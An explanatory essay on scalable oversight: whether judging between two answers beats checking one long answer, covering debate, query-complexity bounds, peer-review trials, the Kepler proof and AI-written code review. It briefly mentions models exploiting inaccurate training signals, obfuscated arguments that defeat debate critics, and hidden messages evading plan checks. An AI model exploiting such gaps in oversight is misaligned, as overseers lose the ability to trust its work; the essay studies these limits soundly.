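# Finding one hidden flaw in a long answer versus choosing between two answers

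## What is the claimed difference between checking one long answer and choosing between two?

Research on supervising AI systems contains an argument that choosing between two answers is easier than checking one, and that this advantage grows as the answers get longer. The argument is spread over many papers and has no standard name. One mistake anywhere can ruin a long proof, so a referee deciding whether to accept it has to rule out mistakes everywhere in it, while someone choosing between two proofs can focus on the places where they differ.

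An *answer* is the whole piece of work being judged, such as a proof, a program, a report, or the record of an AI agent's actions. A *step* is the smallest part of an answer that someone can check by itself, and a *check* is one inspection of one step, used here as the unit of effort. A *decisive flaw* is an error that makes the whole answer wrong or unacceptable, however good the rest is. The *judge* is the person or model that gives the verdict and cannot redo the work. In *single-answer judging*, the judge sees one answer alone and decides whether it is acceptable. In a *comparison*, the judge sees two answers together and decides which is better. Papers on language models call these pointwise and pairwise judging.

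### A derivation with one wrong step

For example, derivation A might calculate a number in 100 steps, each building on earlier ones, but drop a factor of two at step 62. The later steps are valid given what precedes them, so the error carries through to the last line, which gives 36 instead of 72.

A judge who sees only A has few clues about where an error might be. The number 36 looks no stranger than 72, and the judge learns nothing about step 62 from the fact that steps 1 to 61 pass. Checking the steps in order, the judge finds the error on the 62nd check. If A were correct, the judge would need to check all 100 steps to confirm it.

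The judge now also gets a rival derivation, B, which ends at 72, so the judge knows before checking anything that at least one of the two is wrong. If B follows the same route as A, the judge can read them in parallel. They match through step 61, but at step 62 B has twice what A has. This is a *point of disagreement*, a place where two answers make claims that cannot both be true. One check there shows that A dropped the factor. The judge still has to compare 61 pairs of lines, but checking that two lines match takes less work than checking that a line is right.

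This example is an easy case. If B had reached 72 by a different route, the last line might be the only visible disagreement, and the judge would know that there was a flaw but not where. Even here, the judge has found only that A is wrong and that B got step 62 right, and nobody has checked steps 63 to 100 of B.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

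1. An answer is acceptable only if none of its steps contains a decisive flaw.
2. To rule out a decisive flaw, the judge has to look everywhere in the answer.
3. To choose between two answers, the judge needs only a reason to prefer one.
4. The differences between the answers supply such reasons.
5. So the cost of single-answer judging grows with length faster than the cost of comparison.

A single decisive flaw invalidates an answer by definition. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) apply this rule in a system that screens AI-written mathematics before human experts read it. The system rejects a solution if at least one suspected error turns out to be real and serious enough to invalidate the whole solution. They distinguish minor errors from substantial ones and note that the distinction depends on the task, since a slip that is tolerable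 in a proof sketch may cause a severe accident in production.

Whether a real answer has this all-or-nothing form is a factual question. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) model the classic case as a logical AND, in which a claim stands only if all of its sub-claims do. They contrast this with a claim that rests on a majority of the published papers in a field, which one bad paper can undermine only if the majority is a bare one. An argument whose conclusion fails only if many of its steps are wrong is a *robust argument*, and premise 1 does not describe arguments of this kind.

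Premise 2, that the judge must look everywhere, also rests partly on logic. One wrong step is enough to refute the claim that all 100 steps are correct, but confirming it requires checking every step. Nie and colleagues write that "discovering an error requires searching across a solution", whereas someone who already suspects a particular error can concentrate on that one. But the premise also depends on the material. If derivation A was meant to solve an equation, the judge could substitute 36 into the equation and reject A with that single test, without reading any of the derivation. Premise 2 holds fully only where no such shortcut exists and a flaw in one step can't be detected from the others.

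Premise 3 is also, in a weak sense, a point of logic. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, write that a judge who hears two AI systems argue need "only adjudicate between competing solutions" and does not have to solve the problem. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, use the example of choosing where to go on vacation. If the first debater answers "Alaska", a person cannot easily tell whether a better answer exists, but once the second answers "Bali", the person can at least rank the two, and Bali sounds warmer. The first debater then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

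So the preference can flip twice after the judge first has a reason for it. The judge can choose for any reason, but a *correct* choice needs a reason that nothing else in the two answers overturns. Whether the judge can find one without reading everything can no longer be determined by logic alone. In the running example, step 62 proves A wrong, but if B has a decisive flaw at step 80, the judge has chosen between two bad derivations.

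Premise 4 is empirical because it predicts what judges will notice. Guan and Du (2026) write in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* that comparison draws attention to where two options differ, and they give an example. The problem asks how many ways the numbers 1 to 7 can be arranged around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, counting rotations as different. Two solutions share nearly all their reasoning, including that 7 must sit between 1 and 2 and that 6 must be at an end of the remaining block, next to 3. One solution fixes the 7 in place and gets 8, while the other lets the 7 take any of seven positions and gets the correct answer, 56. A judge reading only the first solution could miss that it leaves out the rotations, but the omission is easy to see when the two counts are side by side.

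Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, describe a mechanism that would produce this effect in language models. Models often overlook errors when asked to find them, but can identify an error when given its location. A disagreement between two candidate answers is a clue to where an error is.

The conclusion about length also depends on an assumption that is not among the four premises, that the number of places the judge must examine grows more slowly than the number of steps. Two derivations that diverge at step 62, and differ afterwards only as a consequence, meet this condition whether they have 100 steps or 10,000. Two reports on the same subject by different writers may differ in every sentence, and a judge who follows up each difference then saves no work. Irving and colleagues come closest to addressing length when they consider a request for a 100-page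 summary of the effects of quantitative easing. They propose that each debater commit to a full answer and then reveal small parts of either answer, so that the judge never reads most of the text.

The symposium paper *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) states the contrast most directly. It says that verifying a complete solution may be intractable, while judging between two competing decompositions of the same problem "can be significantly easier". Guan and Hou present this as the idea behind debate, but their experiment tests whether small language models learn to behave as the theory of one debate protocol predicts, not whether judging is easier. Hannah Guan is also an author of the paper with the circle problem, so the two papers are not quite independent sources.

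### Two claims that resemble it

A better-known claim is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle takes many attempts but checking the solution is trivial. He also gives counterexamples. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, tested three models on grading their own solutions, and each model graded steps correctly more often than it had written correct ones.

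The familiar claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one compares a judge with a producer. The claim about long answers compares two tasks for the same judge, checking one long answer and choosing between two, and either claim can be true without the other. A completed Sudoku grid is far easier to check than to produce, but accepting it still means going through 27 rows, columns and boxes. An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write, but if two essays differ only in the date they give for a treaty, one look at an encyclopedia can be enough to choose between them. Nie and colleagues start from the familiar claim and hypothesise a similar gap within checking, between finding an error and confirming one that somebody has already proposed.

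Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, favour comparison for a different reason. A judge who scores answers one at a time has no common scale, so a 7 for one answer need not mean the same as a 7 for another, and plausible wrong answers tend to score too high. A judge who compares two answers side by side does not need a common scale. Guan and Du make the same point in their introduction with the example of an optometrist, who asks the patient to compare two lenses rather than name a prescription. This reasoning would apply equally to two one-line answers. Judges may therefore do better with pairs because they do not need a common scale, in which case the finding would not support the claim about searching long answers.

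### Scalable oversight and debate

Much of the argument comes from work on *scalable oversight*, meaning methods that let a judge supervise work the judge could not produce or fully check unaided. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which a weak judge with the right aims evaluates a more powerful system's output, and the evaluations are used as feedback to train that system. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) stresses that this feedback must stay accurate even when the system surpasses human experts, because models can learn to exploit inaccurate training signals.

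This becomes hard with long answers. Li and colleagues imagine an AI agent that carries out an entire research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many separate decisions and some unwritten requirements, for instance that the agent must not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then report the most surprising one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria of success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. The 100-step derivation is crisp. In fuzzy work, a judge may read a decisive flaw and not recognise it. They add that a body of research can mislead even when every individual result is sound, because the uncertainties in the results are correlated and whoever combines them may treat them as independent. Passing every step is therefore necessary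 for an acceptable answer but sometimes not sufficient, and premise 1 requires no more than that.

*Debate* is the scalable oversight method closest to comparison. In Irving and colleagues' version, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the proposal depends on the hypothesis that in it "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

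Debate gives the judge more than a second answer, though. Irving and colleagues describe a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater claims that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. The other replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem, and they continue until a single inference remains for the judge to check. Here the judge has only one proof, and learns where the alleged mistake is from a *critic*, a person or model that searches an answer and tells the judge where a flaw lies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a form of debate with no rival answer: one model writes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge rules on that solution. Success in such a debate is evidence about critics, and only indirectly about choosing between two answers.

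A critic may also fail to find the flaw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a claim breaks down into sub-claims, only one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one.

### Why so many experiments offer two fixed answers

Researchers who test oversight methods need to know whether the judge was right, which is easiest to check on questions with recorded answers. Kenton and colleagues took existing multiple-choice tests, kept the correct option and one random wrong option for each question, and scored the judge against the recorded answer. Two opposed options also give each debater a side and make it possible to run *consultancy*, a baseline in which experimenters assign a single model one option to argue for, and that option is correct half the time. The *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes the same design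 with judges who had no programming experience and had to say which of two outputs a given function would produce.

Experiments of this kind usually include a *one-is-right promise*, a guarantee that exactly one of the two answers is correct. The extended version of the study by Recchia and colleagues, *Confirmation bias* (2025), includes this promise in the prompt that asked a language model for its own guess: "Exactly one of the answers above is correct."

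Given the promise that one answer is correct, the single check at step 62 that proves A wrong also proves B's 100-step derivation right, although nobody has checked any other step of B. Without the promise, the same check leaves B's correctness open, and a judge who wants to accept B still has to search it for flaws.

Some designs don't promise the judge that exactly one answer is correct. Guan and Du let the judge report no preference, since both candidates may be right or both wrong. In an earlier set of debates on coding and visual puzzles, Elasky and Nakasako let the judge rule that both sides had won or both had lost.

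## How many checks does it take to find one flaw, or to show there is none?

The claim that a judge must look everywhere to rule out a decisive flaw has an exact counterpart in theoretical computer science. A string of n bits can represent an answer with n steps, where each bit is 1 if its step contains a decisive flaw and 0 if it does not. The answer is wrong if at least one bit is 1, which is exactly when the logical OR of the bits is 1. The judge cannot see the bits in advance and needs one check to read each of them.

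*Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* (Buhrman and de Wolf, 2000) surveys results on problems of this type. One measure it covers, certificate complexity, is the number of bits that must be revealed to prove the function's value. For OR, proving that there is a flaw takes one bit, however long the answer is, while proving that there is none takes all n bits.

Certificates measure how many checks it takes to convince a judge who is told where to look. Without that help, a judge needs n checks in the worst case, whichever verdict is correct. Arora and Barak (2006), in *Decision Trees*, prove this by imagining an adversary who makes up the bits as the judge asks for them. The adversary answers 0 to the first n − 1 checks, whichever steps the judge picks. Both verdicts are still possible at that point, so the judge needs the last check to be sure.

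### One hundred steps, one flaw

The assumption of an adversary is pessimistic. Suppose instead that a 100-step derivation has one flaw, equally likely to be at any step. Whatever order the judge follows, the flaw is equally likely to turn up on any check from the first to the 100th, so finding it takes 50.5 checks on average, or (n + 1)/2 for n steps. If there are m flaws at random steps, the judge finds the first one sooner, after (n + 1)/(m + 1) checks on average, which is about 20 checks for four flaws in 100 steps.

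Checking steps at random stops an adversary from exploiting the judge's habits, but the number of checks needed still grows in proportion to the number of steps, n. A judge who checks k random steps finds a single flaw with probability k/n, so catching it two times out of three takes 67 checks for 100 steps and 667 for 1,000. Buhrman and de Wolf give a proof by Noam Nisan that every randomized method needs a number of checks proportional to n. Given a clean answer and a copy with a flaw at step 62, a judge who is right at least two-thirds of the time on each must accept the clean one at least two-thirds of the time and the copy at most one-third of the time. The two answers differ only at step 62, so the judge must check that step with probability at least one-third. The same is true of every other step, so the expected number of checks on the clean answer is at least n/3.

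A judge who stops early does learn something. Start from even odds that the answer has exactly one flaw, at a random step, or none. A flaw escapes k checks with probability (n − k)/n, and Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a flaw remains after k clean checks as (n − k)/(2n − k). For 100 steps:

| Steps checked and found clean | Chance that a flaw remains |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 33% |
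| 80 | 17% |
| 95 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

If a judge checks 80 steps of a 100-step answer and finds no flaw, there is still a 1 in 6 chance that the answer has one. Getting that chance down to 5% takes 95 checks for a 100-step answer and 948 for a 1,000-step answer. The numbers grow almost in proportion because the share of steps the judge can skip depends on how much risk the judge will accept and hardly at all on the answer's length.

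Even odds also overstate the chance that a long answer has no flaw. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, point out that a system with a 1% error rate per step is expected to fail after about 100 steps. If its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

### When the checks are sometimes wrong

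Real judges make mistakes, and their false alarms build up as an answer gets longer. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of clean steps, a clean 100-step answer gets through without a false alarm 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), and a clean 1,000-step answer about 0.004% of the time. Missed flaws don't build up this way. If the judge misses 1% of the flaws it checks, it has a 1% chance of missing a lone flaw, whether the answer has 100 steps or 10,000.

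The obvious remedy is to check each step several times and take a majority vote. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) works out how many checks this takes when each check has a fixed chance of being wrong, below one half, and the errors are independent. To keep the overall risk of a wrong verdict below Q, the judge repeats the check on each of the n steps about log(n/Q) times. This keeps the risk per step below Q/n, so the total risk is at most Q. For a fixed Q, the total number of checks is of order n log n. In the example with 1% errors, a best-of-three vote cuts the error per step to 0.03%, and a flawless 100-step answer passes 97% of the time, with 300 checks. A flawless 1,000-step answer passes only 74% of the time with best of three, but 99% of the time with best of five, which takes 5,000 checks.

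OR can be computed without the logarithmic factor. Feige and colleagues show that order n checks are enough for any fixed risk, and *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple two-stage method that comes close to the smallest possible number. The judge first tests every step to a fixed standard, then rechecks only the steps that looked flawed. With 1% errors, one pass over 100 clean steps raises one false alarm on average. If the judge checks each flagged step twice more, and upholds the flag when either check agrees with it, the method takes about 102 checks and wrongly rejects 2% of clean answers. It also misses a real flaw about 1% of the time, because the judge never returns to a step that looked clean. The judge must be able to choose later checks based on earlier results. Evans and Pippenger, in *Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision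 Trees*, note that a schedule of checks fixed in advance still needs order n log n.

So few checks are enough only when a single flaw ruins the answer. Suppose instead that only the sign of a derivation's last line matters, and each slip flips it. The result is then right whenever the number of slips is even. This function is called parity, and it needs order n log n noisy checks, even if the judge chooses each check based on earlier results. *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2026) proves a general rule behind such results. Let I be the number of bits that would each change the verdict if flipped alone, averaged over all possible inputs. The number of checks needed is then at least of order I log I. For parity, every flip changes the verdict, so I equals n. For OR, I is practically zero, because a typical string of 100 random bits contains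 dozens of 1s, and flipping any one bit leaves OR at 1.

All these results assume independent errors. Feige and colleagues' result holds even if an adversary varies the accuracy of each check, as long as it stays above a fixed level that is better than a coin toss. But a judge who misunderstands a rule will flag the same sound step on every repetition. If each sound step independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being misjudged this way, a flawless 1,000-step answer passes at most 37% of the time, however often the judge repeats the checks. Repetition also doesn't help with a flaw that the judge is unable to recognise.

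Meyerson and colleagues provide some evidence on how far errors are independent, though their model carried out steps rather than checking them. They had a small language model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. They called the model separately for each move and sampled answers until one led by three votes. By their analysis, the votes needed per step grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, as in the repeated checks above. The system finished without an error. But if errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps, and this happened on far more steps when the system accepted long and badly formatted responses. Discarding those responses reduced the number, though one step still took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt also contained the full strategy, so every step was routine, and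 I expect errors to be more correlated on steps that call for judgement.

### Flaws that lie between steps

Two steps can each be sound and still contradict each other. Step 12 of a derivation might assume that x is positive, while step 71 sets x to −3. A judge who checks steps one at a time passes both. To rule out such conflicts, the judge has to check every pair of steps, and 100 steps form 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 / 2). The OR model still applies, with one bit per pair, but clearing an answer ten times as long now takes about a hundred times as many checks, because 1,000 steps form 499,500 pairs. With a 1% false alarm rate, one pass over the pairs of a clean 100-step answer produces about 50 false alarms.

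Arora and Barak give an example where the judge can't skip any pair. The task is to decide whether a network is connected, and each check shows whether two points are directly linked. An adversary can choose the replies so that the verdict stays open until the judge has asked about every pair. Written arguments usually need fewer checks. If each step names the earlier steps it relies on, and none names more than three, the judge has at most 300 pairs to check. This shortcut fails when a step depends on something its author didn't name, as with the unstated assumption about x.

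### Why halving the answer does not help

Showing that a 100-step derivation has no flaw takes 100 checks, because each check rules out only one step. Splitting the derivation in half doesn't reduce the total, since the judge still has to check all 50 steps in each half. By contrast, finding a name in a sorted list of 100 takes at most seven comparisons, because each one rules out about half of the remaining names.

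Halving would work if one test could show whether a whole block of steps contained a flaw. Seven such tests would locate a single flaw among 100 steps, and if there were no flaw, one test of the whole answer would show that. Buhrman and de Wolf's results don't exclude this, since they cover only checks that read a single bit. A second answer can sometimes provide such a test, and so can certain ways of writing proofs.

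Testing only the whole answer is not enough to find the flaw. A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a 2024 essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes a product that 100 workers build together and that fails if any one of them makes a mistake. The launch tests all 100 parts at once. If the product fails, everyone knows some part was bad, but finding out which one would be a large, expensive project of its own.

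### Wentworth and Christiano on whether verification is easy

Wentworth's earlier *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* questions the common claim that checking work is easier than producing it. He traces the belief to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Because NP includes only such problems, it can't show that verification is easier in general. His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it stops.

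Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, replied that most people's confidence comes from everyday experience, such as finding it easier to review a paper than to write one. He thought the counterexample depended on borderline cases. A customer who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and gets a baffling one can reject it.

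His critic in the thread argued instead that verification is hard because a verifier's method has to work for any input, including one an adversary designed to fool it, while someone generating a program needs only one example and can pick an easy one. On this view, reviewing papers seems easy because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. Wei's example of a website in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* shows the same difference. Engineers need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, and a visitor can quickly see whether it works. But the visitor tries only a few of the things users might do, and a claim that the site is secure has to hold for all of them, including whatever an attacker might try.

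Christiano accepted part of this. He attributed the difficulty almost entirely to what he called the "position of the interior", meaning that an attacker can hide a problem in one place while a defender has to spread effort over the whole surface. But he thought a meaningful probability of catching fraud was enough for delegating work to AI. In the OR model, a judge who checks 20 random steps out of 100 catches a single planted flaw one time in five. That is enough to deter a cheat who would lose more than four times as much if caught as he would gain by succeeding. It is a poor basis for accepting the answer, because if the answer was as likely as not to have a flaw before checking, there is still a 44% chance of one after 20 clean checks.

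Christiano also said that people find it hard to tell whether code has a security problem but quite easy to verify a correct claim that it has one. AI systems could make such claims for human overseers to check. In the OR model, this is the certificate of size 1. Another commenter asked how the process would ever end, since programmers could fix each problem the AI pointed out without ever getting a reason to believe that none were left. A certificate that no problems are left has size n. A further comment used complexity theory to make the same distinction, describing the question of whether a plan is free of hidden messages as closer to coNP than to NP. Arora and Barak also liken functions with short certificates for the value 1 to NP, and functions with short certificates for 0 to coNP.

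One objection to the halting example was that the programmer should have to prove that the program halts, and the verifier could then refuse any proof that was too hard to follow. This is a good answer to the example as Wentworth states it, but it replaces an impossible task with a long one, since the verifier still has to check every step of the proof before accepting it.

Christiano and his critic also disagreed about how often people fail to recognise a flaw after it is pointed out, though neither had systematic data. Christiano had looked at results from the underhanded C competition, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. The critic thought the lack of known failures was weak evidence, because people would mostly not notice them, and cited the unreliability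 of juries as a sign that such failures exist. Christiano answered that software allows a better test, since anyone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by attacking the system.

Wentworth's 2024 essay describes a difficulty that the OR model leaves out. He writes that most of the goods in his house are worse than they could be in ways he never noticed when buying them, because he didn't know what to look for, and he expects the same when people delegate alignment research to AI. In the model, the judge has a complete list of n steps to check, but someone buying a refrigerator has no such list. Without knowing n, the buyer can't use the formula for the remaining risk after k clean checks.

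## What does checking a long answer cost in practice?

In the OR model, the judge spends effort checking one step at a time and gets a verdict on that step. Reviewers of real work usually read the whole text once, and nobody records which steps they checked. Experimenters can still plant flaws in a text and count how many such a reading finds.

### Planted errors in medical papers

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on about two weaknesses on average, and none spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. Hiding the authors' names from the reviewers, or asking the reviewers to sign their reports, did not change the number found.

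Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a larger trial at the *BMJ*. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. *Keep calm and carry on* notes that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. A review took a little under two hours, according to figures that Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) collected for *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

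These numbers give a rough estimate of how much reviewing it takes to find a single flaw. If a reviewer notices any given major error 29% of the time (2.58 out of 9), one reviewer will miss it 71% of the time, and three independent reviewers will all miss it 36% of the time. Reducing the chance that everyone misses it to below 5% takes nine reviewers, who would spend about 17 hours in total. But some errors are much harder to see than others. Reviewers noticed biased randomisation most often, and were especially likely to miss errors about the context of the study. If only one reviewer in ten notices an error, it takes 29 reviewers to meet the same 5% standard.

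The 29% may be too low, because a reviewer needs only one decisive flaw to reject a paper. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge in the 2004 report that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had enough to reject it. But this can't fully explain the low figure, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, and they found fewer errors than those who did. They were a sizeable group. Of the reviewers who stayed in the trial after the first paper, 30% had not recommended rejecting it, nor had 42% of those who dropped out.

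Training helped a little. Reviewers who attended a full-day workshop found 2.96 major errors in the next paper, and those who worked through a training package at home found 3.14, compared with 2.13 in the untrained group. The groups spent about the same time reviewing, so trained reviewers found more errors per hour, but about six months later the difference was no longer statistically significant. Adding a specialist may work better. Bruce and colleagues pooled two trials in which journals added a statistical reviewer, and found that this improved the final manuscripts, but giving reviewers a checklist did not.

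The test papers were all ordinary medical manuscripts, so these trials can't show how the effort of checking grows with length. They do show that reading every page falls far short of checking every step. Reading may be especially weak against flaws in how one step follows from another. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes another study with a fictitious manuscript, in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

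### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof had 250 pages of mathematical argument and more than three gigabytes of computer code and data, according to *Welcome to the maths lab* (Thomas, 2004). The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve experts to check it, and they began in 1999 and gave up after four years. The chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that he was 99% certain the proof was correct but that the panel could not certify it. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, said that everything the referees examined was as Hales had claimed, but "it was too hard to look at the whole thing".

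Hales (2024) writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the referees of his proof "became exhausted and quit". The proof did not appear in full until nearly eight years after he submitted it.

Nobody seems to have counted the referees' hours. If each of them spent just one hour a week on the proof, the total would be about 2,400 hours, or nearly ten per page, whereas the medical reviewers spent two hours on a whole paper. So the linear model needs a time per step that fits the material. It may hold quite well within one kind of text and still be useless for predicting how long a proof takes to check from how long a clinical trial report takes.

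The proof also offered unusually few shortcuts for checking. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) quotes the editors who published the proof in 2006. They described many inequalities with "little internal structure", which made it hard for people to check every step reliably. The referees tested particular assertions in detail and found each essentially correct. In the OR model, finding no errors in a small part of an answer hardly reduces the chance that a flaw remains elsewhere, so the 99% must have come mostly from another source. The editors' account suggests that this source was the proof's *approach*, which they wrote had strongly convinced the referees by the end of the review.

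That conviction was justified, but the written proof had a gap. While preparing a more detailed version, Hales and his collaborators found an incomplete argument that took a substantial new section to complete. A later project to check the whole proof by computer took an estimated 20 work-years and corrected hundreds of small errors. According to Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, the most significant error was in the "main estimate", the most technically challenging part of the original text. A referee in 2003 could therefore have correctly certified that the theorem was true, but not that every step of the proof was sound.

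### When the amount of code doubles

The Kepler referees at least tried to check the whole proof. Software companies now face the same problem every week, because AI tools write code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026, at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague would normally review before they take effect.

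| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request was also 1.7 times as long. If medians are a fair guide, each reviewer faced roughly 3.5 times as many lines as before and, under the linear model, would have needed 3.5 times as many hours to review them as closely. Instead, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many as before without comment.

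Code reviewers also seem to be paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers software projects at 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on pull requests with traceable use of AI, and 46% as many on those without. Yet the share of pull requests without traceable AI use that got a formal human review stayed at about 80%. An organisation that tracked only whether somebody had reviewed each change would have missed the drop in comments. Comments measure attention, not defects found, and cleaner code would also attract fewer of them.

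The best evidence He and colleagues have on whether more flaws got through is the rate of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end than at the beginning. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. That is reasonable, because if the company had begun shipping code that immediately broke things, its developers would have been undoing much more of it.

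The revert rate is poor evidence about flaws that reviewers missed. A flaw affects the rate only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change rather than patching it. If twice as many flawed changes got through, but developers with less time to look noticed half as large a share of them, the revert rate would stay the same. The rate also falls when output surges, because new pull requests count in the total before anyone has had time to find their flaws. It would also stay flat if the AI reviewers caught everything that people no longer looked for.

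He and his colleagues also looked at what developers did in the week or two after an AI-written change took effect. The developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. But this measure would also miss a security hole that nobody exploits for a year.

By April 2026 the company was spending $856 per developer per month on its main AI coding tool, or about $19 per pull request. That covers writing the code but not the reviewers' time spent checking it, whose cost is harder to state.

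### Sixty-four readings of one proof

When people don't have time to check a long answer, a model can check it instead, and can do so many times. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and to grade them. A proof gets 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it has a fatal one. A single grading can easily miss a subtle flaw, so on the hardest problems the system stops early only when a proof has passed 64 separate gradings.

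For each problem, the system starts with 64 candidate proofs and grades each one 64 times, which takes 4,096 readings. It then keeps the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight of its gradings, preferably ones that report a fault, and writes a new version from each of the 512 pairs. This continues for up to 16 rounds. If every new version is also graded 64 times, one round takes 32,768 readings and a full run takes about half a million.

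The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs that the system ranked highest. The proofs for the problems they counted as fully solved had passed all 64 gradings, and on the other problems the model had usually identified real faults in its own work. The test covered only 24 competition problems, but unanimous approval does seem to have been a sign that a proof was correct.

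The benefit of an extra reading depends on how visible the flaw is, and every extra reading is also another chance to reject a sound proof. The table assumes independent readings, each with a 10% chance of catching the flaw in a flawed proof and a 1% chance of reporting a nonexistent fault in a sound one. Both rates are invented for illustration.

| Readings, all of which must pass | Flawed proof accepted | Sound proof rejected |
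| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 1% |
| 8 | 43% | 8% |
| 32 | 3% | 28% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 47% |

Going from 32 readings to 64 reduces false acceptances by 3 percentage points but increases false rejections by 19. For a sound proof to pass all 64 readings 95% of the time, the false alarm rate per reading would have to be below 0.08%. A search like this one can tolerate a much higher rate because it has hundreds of other candidates and needs only one to pass. But when a judge has to accept or reject one particular answer, rejecting half of all sound work would make the verdict nearly worthless.

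Shao and colleagues use a less strict rule when they label proofs to train the grader. If a grading includes a fault report, the model checks several times whether the fault is real, and the report counts only if most of these checks confirm it. This resembles the two-stage method for noisy checks, in which the judge rechecks only the steps that looked flawed.

The weak point in the arithmetic is the assumption that readings are independent. In the contest runs, a single model wrote and graded the proofs, so a mistake it can't recognise will get through 64 readings as easily as one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as solvers and verifiers on nine sets of problems. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to wrongly accept answers that they or models from the same family had written, but slightly less likely to wrongly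 accept answers from other families. These were general-purpose models, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2 was specially trained as a grader, and the contest results suggest that the training helped. Still, if 5% of flawed proofs contain an error that the grader can't detect, no number of readings will bring false acceptances below 5%, and a second model from another family might be a better use of compute than readings 33 to 64.

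Each reading covers the whole proof, so 64 readings process about 64 times its length, and the total grows linearly with the length of the proof. The n log n result implies that the number of readings should also increase slowly as proofs get longer. Language models also tend to become less accurate as their input grows, which further increases the computation needed to check a long proof.

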